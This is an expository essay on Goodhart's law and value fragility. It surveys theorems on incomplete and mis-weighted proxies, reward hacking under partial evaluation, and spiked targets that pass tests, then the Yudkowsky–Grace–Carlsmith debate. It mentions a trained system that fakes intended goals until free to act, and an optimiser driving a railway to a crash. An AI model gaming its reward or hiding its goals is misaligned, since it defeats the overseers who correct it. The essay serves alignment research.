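| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The last step adds 1% to the proxy and takes 12% off true value.

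To explain the turning point, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the true value that a small increase in it adds, divided by the budget that increase uses. At the start, a unit of budget spent on revenue adds seven times as much true value as a unit spent on diversity. Optimising the proxy therefore raises true value at first, even though the proxy ignores diversity. When all four features reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and every later trade loses more true value than it gains.

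### Why omitted features fall to their floors

The central result says that if the optimiser settles on a state, every omitted feature is at its floor in that state. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the optimiser has settled on a state in which diversity, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor.
2. Lower diversity slightly. The proxy score stays the same.
3. The cost falls, because every feature costs something.
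4. Spend the saving on a little more ad revenue. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score.
5. The original state therefore didn't have the highest proxy score, so the optimiser would not have settled there.

The same argument applies to any omitted feature. It holds whatever the exchange rate between features, so the optimiser will give up a great deal of diversity for a tiny amount of revenue if that is the best trade left.

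The proof also doesn't require people to value the features the proxy measures. Neth points out that it therefore covers a proxy that is only correlated with what people want. If people care about *x* and the proxy measures *y*, optimising the proxy drives *x* to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

The third step is the most open to question. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee complained that the assumptions about what always increases were "doing a lot of work". For example, a factory might maximise output and place no value on its workers' health in itself. If sick workers produce less, cutting their health saves nothing, and the proof fails at the third step. The factory will look after its workers to the extent that this raises output. The theorem therefore applies to features that use up resources the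 proxy could use, and a feature that helps the proxy is protected only for as long as it helps.

### Happiness without beauty

Neth works through a smaller example with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can go below zero, and a state is feasible if

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

True value is happiness plus beauty, $x + y$, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is just $x$. Each extra unit of a feature doubles the amount of the budget it uses, so an even split maximises true value. Both features are then about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. Maximising the proxy instead sets $y$ to 0, which leaves 19 for $2^x$. Happiness and true value are then both about 4.25.

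Whether the optimiser has done harm depends on where it started. It has made things worse if it started from (3, 3), which is worth 6, but slightly better if it started from (2, 2), which is worth 4.

The model doesn't say which route the optimiser takes, but suppose it spends any spare budget before it cuts beauty.

| Starting from (3, 3) | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
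| No spare budget left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

From (2, 2), the spare budget alone raises happiness to 4 and true value to 6. The last two rows then follow as before. Stopping when true value reached 6 would have gained 2 instead of 0.25, so even the start that ends in a small gain involves overoptimisation.

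Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe something similar in systems that learn from rewards. Every way of behaving corresponds to a point in a bounded region. The learner moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest, and the true reward may rise too. When the learner reaches the edge of the region, it has to turn and follow the edge, and the true reward may then stop rising. Reaching the edge corresponds to running out of spare budget in Neth's example.

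### How far is there to fall?

A world with happiness and no beauty is worth 4.25, while the worst feasible state, with neither, is worth 0. The proxy omits half of what matters, but it isn't a catastrophic proxy, because optimising it doesn't drive true value to its lowest possible level. True value stays above that level because beauty can't go below zero.

If beauty could fall to −100, perhaps because the world can contain things much worse than plainness, the optimiser would push it that low. Happiness would rise from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would drop to about −96.

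The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalises this. It relies on a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For any level of true value, the set of states that are within the cost limit and worth at least that much, ignoring the floors, must be compact. For practical purposes, this means that moving far enough in any direction either breaks the budget or drops below the chosen level. If Compactness holds, any proxy that omits a feature leads to an arbitrarily bad result, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. If it doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

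For any level of true value, say 1, compactness ensures that one of the states worth at least that much has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can raise the score by cutting an omitted feature further and using the freed budget to increase the proxy, if the floor allows it. Once the score exceeds the highest available among states worth at least 1, the world must be worth less than 1.

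One NeurIPS referee restated the theorem as a near-tautology: moving arbitrarily far can fail to do arbitrary harm only if one can move arbitrarily far without doing arbitrary harm. The referee was unsure whether it was a strength or a weakness that the results reduced to simple intuitions, and raised the score after the authors agreed to simplify the model. A supporting result may be more informative. It shows that, under some technical assumptions, Compactness holds if the sensitivity of each feature never rises as the feature grows and eventually falls towards zero. Ordinary diminishing returns can therefore produce the unlimited loss, if the floors permit it.

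Neth thinks Compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. One is that it doesn't show that anyone will be worse off. The theorem describes what would happen if the floors were low, and they may not be. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, yet the optimiser that starts from (2, 2) makes things better.

The other is that Compactness excludes any true value function that has a worst possible level. Choose a level below that worst one. Every state that the cost limit allows is then worth at least that much, and the cost limit alone lets features fall without end, so the set isn't compact. But proxies can obviously do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth demonstrates this by replacing $x + y$ with

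$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}}$$

which squeezes every value into the range between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. The best state is the same as before, and the proxy still pushes the world into the same corner, but Compactness now fails.

This second objection seems to rule out Compactness as a general account of when proxies do harm, but the theorem still holds for worlds where things can always get worse.

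### Balance

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their floors, so under this condition it can't lead to one of the best states. Neth compares this to bargaining over a fixed pot of money, where the fairest deal would normally give something to at least one person who is absent from the negotiation. Minimal Balance fails, as it should, in the earlier budget example, where spending everything on the second good was the best plan by both standards.

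Missing the best possible world isn't much of a disaster, though, and the start from (2, 2) satisfies Minimal Balance. A stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted feature is above its floor at the start, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. When it holds, an optimiser that settles on the proxy's maximum must leave the world worse than it began. The best feasible state with beauty at its floor is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) and fails from (2, 2), which matches the outcomes.

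These conditions also require a less detailed notion of true value. Compactness requires a numerical scale, Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best.

Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it supports. Once we know that the omitted features end up at their floors, little is left to prove if we assume that this is worse than the status quo. The advantage of Actual Balance is that people can judge it case by case. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may do more good research at first, but later its members flood the journals with variations on the same paper. To apply Actual Balance, we ask whether any number of papers could make up for research of no significance. Most people would probably say no, and they don't need a formula for research quality to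 decide.

The condition doesn't give the size of the loss, which Neth measures in two ways. The *ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best possible state and the proxy's optimum, about 2.4 in the happiness example. It is also the most value that anyone should give up to discover the true value function and maximise that instead. The *actual proxy loss* compares the proxy's optimum with the starting state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where a negative loss is a gain. Neither balance condition implies that the loss is catastrophic. A catastrophic loss requires an omitted feature whose floor is terrible, and the model takes the floors as given.

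### The long run

All these theorems describe where optimisation ends. They don't cover how quickly it gets there or how much good it does on the way. Neth notes that any claim about speed would need further assumptions about the path optimisation takes. True value may also fall from the first step.

In the happiness example, an optimiser that has reached 94% of the highest possible proxy score still leaves the world worth 6. Nearly all the damage comes from the last 6%. A different budget would give a different figure, but the example shows that the theorem about the maximum doesn't automatically apply to an optimiser that scores well without reaching it. Outside events can also keep an omitted feature above its floor if the optimiser doesn't fully control the world. Neth mentions this possibility but thinks it would be unwise to rely on it.

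### Changing the proxy on the way

A fixed proxy might do less harm if someone could correct it in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies, and then combine them.

One remedy is to make the optimiser keep every feature the proxy omits at its present level. The designers can then use the true value function, with those levels filled in, as the proxy, so every gain on the proxy is a real gain. But the optimiser would have to protect features that nobody has listed. A NeurIPS referee added that keeping features constant may itself be a bad idea. For example, if a tree is growing and the proxy omits its height, the optimiser has to keep cutting the tree back.

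The other remedy is to let a person revise the proxy, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. This doesn't help in the worst case, because the machine could destroy a huge amount of some omitted feature for a tiny gain before the next check. It would then be safest to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it never reduces an omitted feature without using the freed resources to increase the proxy. Under that assumption, optimising a proxy made of the most sensitive features is guaranteed to improve the world, at least for small changes. For the website, revenue and quality are the right choice until all four features reach 5. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, which is why Wiener wanted a handle in the self-steering car.

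Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive features and everything else stays fixed, the world converges on the best feasible state.

It is hard to know which features those are. Calculating sensitivities requires both the true value function and the cost function, and the NeurIPS referee who gave the tree example remarked that anyone who had the true value function could use it as the target. Neth makes the same objection and prefers to stop optimising when things get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change.

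### An optimiser that cares a little

The model assumes that the optimiser has no interest in what the proxy omits, but a real agent might have some. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) allows for this by adapting a result from economics. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people with several tasks move their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

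In the version by Wang and Huang, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of quality, each with diminishing returns, but an evaluation system rewards only some of them. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the agent's behaviour is driven by the reward rather than by the designer's own goals, which the agent has partly taken on. The agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an unrewarded quality, and usually puts in less. It still puts some effort into every quality if the first bit of effort on each is productive enough.

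Suppose two qualities matter equally but the system measures only one, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal is to split effort evenly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the unmeasured quality gets 20% of the effort and true value falls by 5%. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it gets 1% and true value falls by 23%. At $\lambda = 1$, which Wang and Huang exclude, it gets nothing, as in the model with floors. In this example, even a modest concern for the unmeasured quality prevents most of the loss.

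The qualities share one budget, so the effort each one gets depends on how their weights compare with one another. Wang and Huang also claim that, if all qualities are equally easy to produce, a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the reward gives it less than its true weight, but this isn't right in general. If the reward in the example gives the measured quality a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, that quality still gets 76% of the effort at $\lambda = 0.5$, because the agent undervalues the other quality even more.

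### When the target includes everything

Designers might list every feature that people value and get only the relative weights wrong. Cross and colleagues call the resulting target a *tradeoff proxy*. It rises with every feature that true value rises with, but it may trade one feature for another at a different rate. For example, if true value is $2a + b$, the proxy might be $a + 2b$.

Their theorem uses the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nobody can increase one feature without reducing another. For a bounded set of feasible states, it says that some tradeoff proxy drives true value down to a given level or lower exactly when some point on the frontier is worth that level or less. (If the best scores are available only in the limit, the frontier includes the limiting points.)

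One half of the proof shows that a state below the frontier can't have the highest score on a tradeoff proxy, because some other state has more of one feature and no less of the rest. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means optimisation ends on the frontier and the result can't be worse than the worst point there.

The other half shows that any point on the frontier can be the top-scoring state. With two features, the frontier can be drawn as a curve. For any point on it, no other feasible state is at least as good on both features, so the area above and to the right of the point contains no other feasible states. A contour line of the proxy can follow the edges of that area, in the shape of a slightly opened L, and touch the feasible states only at the chosen point. A proxy with this contour increases with both features and scores the chosen point above every other feasible state.

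Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. The agent's goals are to serve more meals and to have more satisfied customers, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. Some tradeoff proxy reaches its maximum when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and customer satisfaction is as low as it can be. The agent would always choose higher satisfaction if it could serve the same number of meals, but in this restaurant raising satisfaction always means serving fewer.

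In Neth's happiness example, including a feature in the proxy helps a great deal even when its weight is quite badly wrong. The proxy is $x + cy$, where $c$ is the weight on beauty and its correct value is 1. The optimum is worth 6.64 with the correct weight, 6.47 if $c$ is one half, and about 5.05 if $c$ is one tenth. If $c$ is one nineteenth or less, beauty disappears and the result is the same as if the proxy had omitted it.

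That tolerance comes from the curved budget. In the next table, true value is still $2a + b$ and the proxy is still $a + 2b$, and only the set of feasible combinations changes. Neither feature can be negative.

| Feasible combinations | Best true value | True value at the proxy's maximum | Worst true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle: each feature can reach 10 independently | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Quarter circle: $a^2 + b^2 \le 100$ | 22.4 | 17.9 | 0 |
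| Triangle: $a + b \le 10$ | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Rhombus with corners (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4) | 20 | 10 | 10 |

In the rectangle, the features don't compete, so the wrong weights do no harm. In the quarter circle, each further gain in one feature means giving up more of the other, so optimising the proxy leads to a compromise. In the triangle, the trade-off is constant, so optimising the proxy puts the whole budget into the wrong feature. The rhombus gives the same final value as the triangle, but that value is now the lowest available, so the proxy counts as catastrophic.

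A fully catastrophic tradeoff proxy is possible only if there is a state that is never better on every feature, or worse on every feature, than another state. The two far corners of the rhombus are such states. Cross and colleagues consider shapes with such states possible but not very natural, along with shapes that rule out even partial catastrophe. For example, the rhombus excludes the state (0, 0), which would mean that nobody could waste the whole budget.

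The two theorems also differ in strength. If a proxy omits a feature that competes for the budget, every optimiser that settles on the proxy's maximum reduces that feature to its minimum. If the proxy includes every feature, the only guarantee is that some choice of tradeoffs would lead to the worst point on the frontier. Cross and colleagues don't estimate how likely training is to produce that choice, which they say would require a probability distribution over the targets an AI might end up with.

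## A small error in a target, searched over every possible state

A target that rises with everything people value can still weigh those things wrongly. A target can also be exactly right about almost every state of the world and badly wrong about a few. If one of those few scores highest, a strong optimiser will bring that state about.

*Value fragility* is the usual name for the claim that a world optimised hard for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless when judged by the right ones. The name comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009).

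### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the details of human morals and of what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.

Yudkowsky argues mainly from examples. A mind with nearly all human values but no boredom, the dislike of repetition, might work out the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about anything real. It would feel that it had helped a friend or found the perfect lover without having done either. A third might share every human value except the value of conscious experience. It would make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this is possible because consciousness still confuses him.

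He thinks more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal, though not all of them. He would be fine with a galaxy of aliens with incomprehensible hobbies, and thinks success would look roughly like that. If the inheritance fails, he expects a dull future, and his stock example is a universe full of paperclips.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily get bored, because an efficient agent explores only while exploring is useful and then repeats the best option it has found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution. A commenter under the essay asked how a paperclip maximiser could be dull if it had to master fusion, space travel and the dismantling of planets. The maximiser would keep doing these things only while they produced more paperclips, just as the factory in the budget model looks after its workers only while that raises output.

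Yudkowsky wrote that a full defence of the claim would draw on about three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he didn't attempt one in the essay. His examples all involve removing a value completely, which is a large error even if it affects only one value, so we can't learn much from them about a target in which every value is nearly right.

### One wrong state is enough

Cross and colleagues study smaller errors. In their model, researchers train an agent and then let it optimise the world. The researchers can't make the agent's target identical to true value, but they can guarantee that it passes a test of similarity. Cross and colleagues ask whether a catastrophic target could pass the same test.

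Under their definition, a proxy is catastrophic only if true value ends up at its lowest level whichever optimiser is used and whatever baseline it starts from, provided that every state has some chance at the start. If even one of the top-scoring states is decent, some optimiser would choose it, so the proxy doesn't count. They also define partial catastrophe, in which true value ends up at or below some chosen level.

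Their simplest world has a finite number of states. Each state has two scores, its true value and its value under the target, both on a scale from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). In the test, the target can be wrong about at most a share β of the states.

Suppose first that people consider no state perfect, so every true value is below 1. A catastrophic proxy can then pass any test that allows a single mistake. One such proxy matches true value everywhere except at the worst state, which it scores as 1. That state has the highest score, so a strong enough optimiser will bring it about. The only stricter test allows no mistakes, and true value is the only target that passes it.

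The result is milder if some states are perfect. A worst state with a score of 1 then only ties with them, and an optimiser might choose a perfect state instead. A catastrophic proxy must therefore underrate every perfect state as well as overrate a worst one. Cross and colleagues prove this for cases in which true value takes at least three different levels. In a world of a million states, 10,000 of them perfect, that takes 10,001 errors, so a test that kept the error rate below 1% would rule out total catastrophe. The tolerable error rate rises with the proportion of perfect states.

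Part of this protection comes from capping scores at 1, so that no mistake can give a terrible state more than a perfect score. If a faulty target could give one state a score of 2, a single mistake would again be enough.

### The railway junction

Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People would most like both trains to go straight on, because turning slows a train down. If both trains turn, they crash. The agent's target matches true value for the three safe states but gives the crash a score of 1.

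| State | True value | Agent's target |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The example doesn't include a baseline distribution, so we assume for illustration that, without the agent, each safe state has a probability of 0.333 and the crash has a probability of 0.001. The next table shows what the Boltzmann optimiser does as its strength $k$ increases.

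| | $k=0$ | $k=5$ | $k=20$ | $k=50$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 33.3% | 68.7% | 96.1% | 69.2% | 1.5% |
| Only train 2 turns | 33.3% | 25.3% | 1.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Only train 1 turns | 33.3% | 5.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Crash | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 30.8% | 98.5% |
| Average score on the target | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Average true value | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

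Up to about $k=17$, every increase in strength makes the railway better on average, because the agent is learning to avoid pointless turns and the crash is still too rare to matter much. By $k=100$, the agent crashes the trains almost every time.

An agent with the correct target would also average 0.82 at $k=5$, and it would average 0.90 at $k=20$. A railway manager who looked at average results under weak optimisation could not tell which agent she had. Improvement under weak optimisation can rule out a target that is wrong about common states, because such a target tends to do badly from the start. But it is no evidence about strong optimisation, because the correct target and the catastrophic one lead to nearly the same early improvement.

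She would do better to count crashes, which have already more than tripled by $k=5$. But counting works only because crashes were common enough to count. If the baseline probability of a crash were one in a billion, it would still be only about one in 46 million at $k=20$. A crash would become the likeliest outcome near $k=196$ instead of $k=58$, and by then the railway would have a much longer record of excellent service.

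A serious test may catch a target that is wrong about one state in four, but a single mistake gets harder to catch with each extra switch, because the number of states doubles. With 20 switches there are over a million states, and a test would have to guarantee an error rate below about one in a million to exclude a target with one fatal mistake.

### A spike on the worst state

In the finite-world test, any difference in score counts as a mistake. Cross and colleagues also consider a test that allows small errors, in a world where states vary continuously, such as a fixed number of atoms that can take any positions in a box. True value and the target must both change without jumps and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Testers draw states at random, and the target passes if the chance of an error larger than α is below β. The testers can favour some regions over others, but every individual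 state must have zero probability of being drawn.

However small α and β are, there is always a catastrophic proxy that passes. The proof builds one from true value:

1. Lower all the scores near 1 a little and raise all the scores near 0 a little, by less than α. The test ignores these changes.
2. Pick a worst state and add a spike there that rises to a score of 1.
3. Pick some other state and add a dip to 0, so that the target still covers the whole range.
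4. Make the spike and the dip so thin that the testers land in either of them with a probability below β.

The tip of the spike is now the only state with a score of 1. As optimisation strength grows, probability concentrates around it, and true value falls to 0.

The small changes in the first step replace the marking down of every perfect state in the finite world. Each perfect state marked down there used up one of the mistakes that the test allowed, but the tolerance covers all the small changes at once, so having many perfect states no longer protects anyone.

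In an invented example, a single number between 0 and 1 completely describes the world and is also its true value. Testers sample states uniformly and accept a target if its error exceeds 0.1 in fewer than 1% of draws. The target matches the true value, limited to the range from 0.05 to 0.95, except in two places. It has a spike at 0, the worst state, where its score starts at 1 and falls to 0.05 by state 0.003, and a dip that extends 0.003 on either side of 0.5. All errors larger than 0.1 lie within these 0.9% of states, so the target passes. If every state is equally likely at the start, the Boltzmann optimiser raises average true value from 0.5 to 0.95 at $k=50$, but the average falls to 0.13 at $k=200$ and below 0.01 at $k=300$.

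Testers who knew which state was worst could check it every time. If there is only one worst state, this would rule out total catastrophe, because the spike couldn't be exactly there. But the spike could be on a neighbouring state that is almost as bad. Cross and colleagues point out that proxies that drive true value arbitrarily close to zero would still pass.

### Would training produce a spike?

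Like the theorem on tradeoff proxies, these theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say the target with the spike is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural targets that pass a strict test to align well with what people want.

One could estimate how likely a catastrophe is by starting from a *simplicity prior*, a probability distribution that gives a target more probability the shorter its description is. There is some evidence that machine-learning systems favour simple functions, and a target that matches true value except for a spike on the worst state looks more complicated than true value alone.

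But the length of a description depends on the language. The spiked target is very simple in a programming language that has a one-letter command for it. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language (formally, a universal Turing machine) can make the probability of a given target as large or as small as one likes. A simplicity prior therefore doesn't settle the question unless we also know which language comes closest to the way real training favours some functions over others, and nobody has worked that out for the targets in these models.

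The theorems still matter to anyone who wants a guarantee, because they show that a low error rate on randomly chosen states isn't enough to provide one. A guarantee also requires some further fact about training. Whether such a fact exists is an empirical question, and the spike alone is a poor reason to think it doesn't.

### If every error is small

Some tests would exclude the spike. Suppose that the target is never wrong by more than ε in any state at all. Call the best state by true value $x$ and the state that scores highest on the target $y$, and write $f$ for true value and $g$ for the target. Then

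$$f(y) \ge g(y)-\varepsilon \ge g(x)-\varepsilon \ge f(x)-2\varepsilon$$

The target's score for $y$ is at most ε too high, its score for $x$ is at most ε too low, and $y$ scores at least as high as $x$. The final state is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, however strong the optimiser is. In the railway example with ε at 0.1, the agent might score both "both straight" and "only train 2 turns" at 0.8 and pick the worse one, losing 0.2. It could never prefer the crash, which would score at most 0.1.

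So a target that is approximately right everywhere is safe to maximise. For this reason, some researchers describe Goodhart's law as a problem of generalisation, in which an approximation that works well for familiar states fails for unfamiliar ones. "Slightly wrong values" can mean either a tiny error everywhere or a huge error somewhere, and only the huge error can produce a catastrophe of this kind.

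It is hard to guarantee that every error is small, because a single large error breaks the guarantee. Testing a random sample can estimate how common large errors are, but it can't rule out a rare one. If testers check a million random states and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about three in a million. A junction with 30 switches has about a billion states, so more than 3,000 of them could still be wrong.

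If testers knew that scores change slowly from one state to the next, they could check a grid of states and infer the scores in between. But if the world has 20 dimensions, a grid with only ten points along each has $10^{20}$ states. The testers would also need some reason to believe that the agent's target has no steep spikes, which is what they were trying to find out.

Another approach is to check only the highest-scoring states, since a strong optimiser will go there. This works easily at the junction, because anyone who looked for the top-scoring state would find the crash. In a larger world, the testers would have to search as thoroughly as the agent eventually will. They would also have to recognise a bad state, which may be difficult if it is unlike anything they have seen before.

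### Faces and values

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, doubts that the errors of real AI systems would be of the dangerous kind. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she argues that human values are a region rather than a single point. People's values differ, and probably still would after long reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fall inside that region, a future it shapes should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person.

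Grace thinks incentives can also keep behaviour acceptable across a larger region of values. Most unusually evil people do nothing very terrible most of the time, because it isn't in their interest. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable creatures, but not empty. The question is then how close an AI's values need to be and how close training can get them, and nobody knows either.

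She sees two reasons why training might miss by too much. Training on a finite number of examples leaves some error, though more data reduces it. Training might also accidentally produce a system that has quite different goals and pretends to have the intended ones until it is free to act. That would be very bad, but the danger wouldn't depend on value being fragile, because the system's values would be more than slightly wrong.

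In her best-known argument, she compares human values to human faces. A face without a nose immediately stops looking like a typical face, so one could call faces fragile, but a system trained to generate faces almost never leaves out the nose. Leaving it out is the kind of mistake a child makes when drawing from memory. Grace thinks that leaving out boredom is the corresponding mistake for someone writing down human values from memory, which she guesses was closer to the plan in 2009. She also says she can't describe a target that is close enough to human values for an AI to have learned it in training and is still an absolute disaster.

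This is a strong reply to the examples in *Value is Fragile*. It is weaker against the spike, because a face generator and an optimiser use what they have learned differently. The generator draws typical faces, so a rare error stays rare. Grace says she once saw the generator produce a face made of neon green goo, and guesses that engineers could make such cases very uncommon. A strong optimiser would search for the image that scores highest as a face, and if the green goo scored highest, it would produce green goo every time.

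Experiments on vision networks provide some evidence of what such a search finds. When researchers adjust an image only to make part of a network respond as strongly as possible, they often get noise and strange high-frequency patterns that look like nothing to a person. These networks had learned from labelled pictures alone, and a system with richer experience might have fewer such errors. Still, the result shows that a network can be good at recognising ordinary images while parts of it respond most strongly to meaningless patterns.

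Grace also replies that real systems may never search that hard. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it. She argues that many useful systems could reliably push towards a goal without hunting for new and strange ways to achieve it. If maximising a slightly wrong target is as destructive as claimed, buyers also have a reason to prefer weaker optimisers, since smaller versions of the same problem would spoil their own results. In the railway example, this is the claim that $k$ stays below 20. That could well be true of most products, but it concerns how people will build AI and is no evidence that the target itself is safe.

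### Fragile under which changes?

Grace had raised similar doubts in an earlier post, which drew many pages of replies but little agreement. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who reviewed the exchange, thought people were arguing about different propositions. In his view, value fragility measures how sensitive the final outcome is to changes in the initial goals, and it is not well defined until we specify the changes and what happens after them.

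The outcome of pursuing a flawed target depends on how hard the system optimises and on the society around it. A maximiser and a milder optimiser can have the same flawed target and reach very different outcomes. Turner gives the example of recommendation algorithms, which might have done less damage in a society that already managed the effects of such systems well. Two people might therefore agree completely about how far a target is from human values, yet one will call value fragile because they imagine a single maximiser taking over quickly, while the other will deny it because they imagine many limited systems under constant correction.

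Another participant thought a measure of distance was missing. Two sets of values may seem close to a person but be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, or the reverse. It would then be useful to ask under which measure value is fragile. In the models covered so far, whether value is fragile depends on the measure.

| How the target resembles true value | Worst possible result of unlimited optimisation |
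|---|---|
| It is wrong about a limited share of a finite list of states | The worst state, if the limit allows one mistake plus one for each perfect state |
| It is close except in a small share of continuously varying states | The worst state, however strict the limits |
| It rises with everything people value but trades goods off differently | The worst point on the Pareto frontier |
| It is within ε of true value in every state | A state at most 2ε worse than the best |

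Grace's comparison with faces uses another measure, roughly how often a person would notice something wrong. This is close to the measures in the first two rows, which allow the worst outcomes. But the table lists worst cases and Grace is talking about likely ones, so her argument still holds if the worst cases are rare enough in practice.

Turner also noted that the original claim isn't specifically about AI. It concerns whatever ends up steering the future, which could be humanity or people working with limited AI tools. If nothing steers towards human values, the future won't be optimised for them. Concluding that such a future would contain "almost nothing of worth" requires a further step. Turner suggested that this step might be competition for resources, since a decent world by human standards takes resources, and most other goals would be better served by using them differently. The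 budget model assumes this competition, but it doesn't follow from the spike theorems.

### Human beings as paperclip maximisers

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument that small errors of every kind are ruinous. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting world would fall rapidly. Grace's point about missing noses doesn't rebut this claim, because a mutation needn't remove anything.

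The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is *extremal Goodhart*. Among the states people ordinarily choose between, a slightly wrong target may rise and fall with true value. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, where this relationship may break down. If it breaks down completely, we should expect the state that scores highest on the target to be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anyone.

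The railway example shows what this adds to the theorems. The mistaken score of 1 fell on the worst possible state. If it fell on one of the four states at random instead, strong optimisation would end at a true value of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 or 0, for an average of 0.5. That is worse than the 0.67 the railway had with no optimisation, but it isn't a disaster, because most states of a railway junction are acceptable. If only one state in a billion were acceptable, a randomly placed mistake would almost always lead to disaster, even with no reason for it to fall on the worst state.

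Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, and says its defenders need to explain much more about when and why the relationship between the target and true value breaks down. A target with many small errors but no large ones would be safe by the 2ε bound, however large the space was. The argument also leaves out that targets are usually trained on human examples.

Carlsmith's main concern is that the argument, as usually stated, puts no limit on which differences count. If any slight difference in values is ruinous under extreme optimisation, then differences between people should be ruinous too. Some of his friends would accept a future of repeated perfect experiences, or one spent inside machines that only simulate contact with reality, both of which Yudkowsky's essay describes as worthless. If they still held those views after reflection, they would in effect be paperclip maximisers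 from Yudkowsky's point of view.

Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several lines of the San Francisco area's rail network share a track through the middle of the map, so it hardly matters which train a passenger takes there. Further out, one line goes to Richmond and another goes in the opposite direction to Warm Springs. Moral systems likewise overlap on familiar cases, such as the wrongness of stealing from the poor, because people built them to fit those cases. Taken to extremes, they lead to completely different worlds. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering and might prefer an empty universe. Even two classical utilitarians could each fill the galaxy with a slightly different version of perfect pleasure and consider the other's galaxy a waste.

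One reply to the extremal argument is that people would converge on the same values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. Shared bodies and brains may help, but it's unclear from the argument how much similarity would be enough. Someone who took the argument literally would distrust everyone else, and then her own future self, whose values might change slightly after reading a book. Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith accepts that conclusion. Carlsmith thinks a great many people, given unlimited power, would produce something far better than paperclips.

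If he is right, the general argument proves too much, and at least some differences in values are survivable even under extreme optimisation. That would support Grace's claim that there is a region of acceptable values, but it wouldn't show that AI systems fall inside it. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, and an AI trained on human examples shares only some of the results of these. Carlsmith suggests using differences between people that turn out not to be ruinous as evidence about which differences in an AI might not be ruinous either.

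He also thinks the thought experiment is misleading in a more basic way, because it concerns how good the world would be if one agent took control of everything and optimised it without limit. People with different values live together by relying on laws, incentives and checks and balances, so they have never had to trust one another with absolute power. A commenter under *Value is Fragile* made a similar point. The commenter agreed that relentlessly pursuing an imprecise target would produce a dull universe, but doubted that this could happen unless a single agent gained an overwhelming advantage over everything else.

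A reader of Carlsmith's essay took this further, arguing that if adding powerful beings with different values to the world were bad for us, population growth would be too, since every new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet few people would expect to be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. The comparison is fair as long as the newcomers don't take control of everything, and the reader accepted that AI systems could be different if they were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans.

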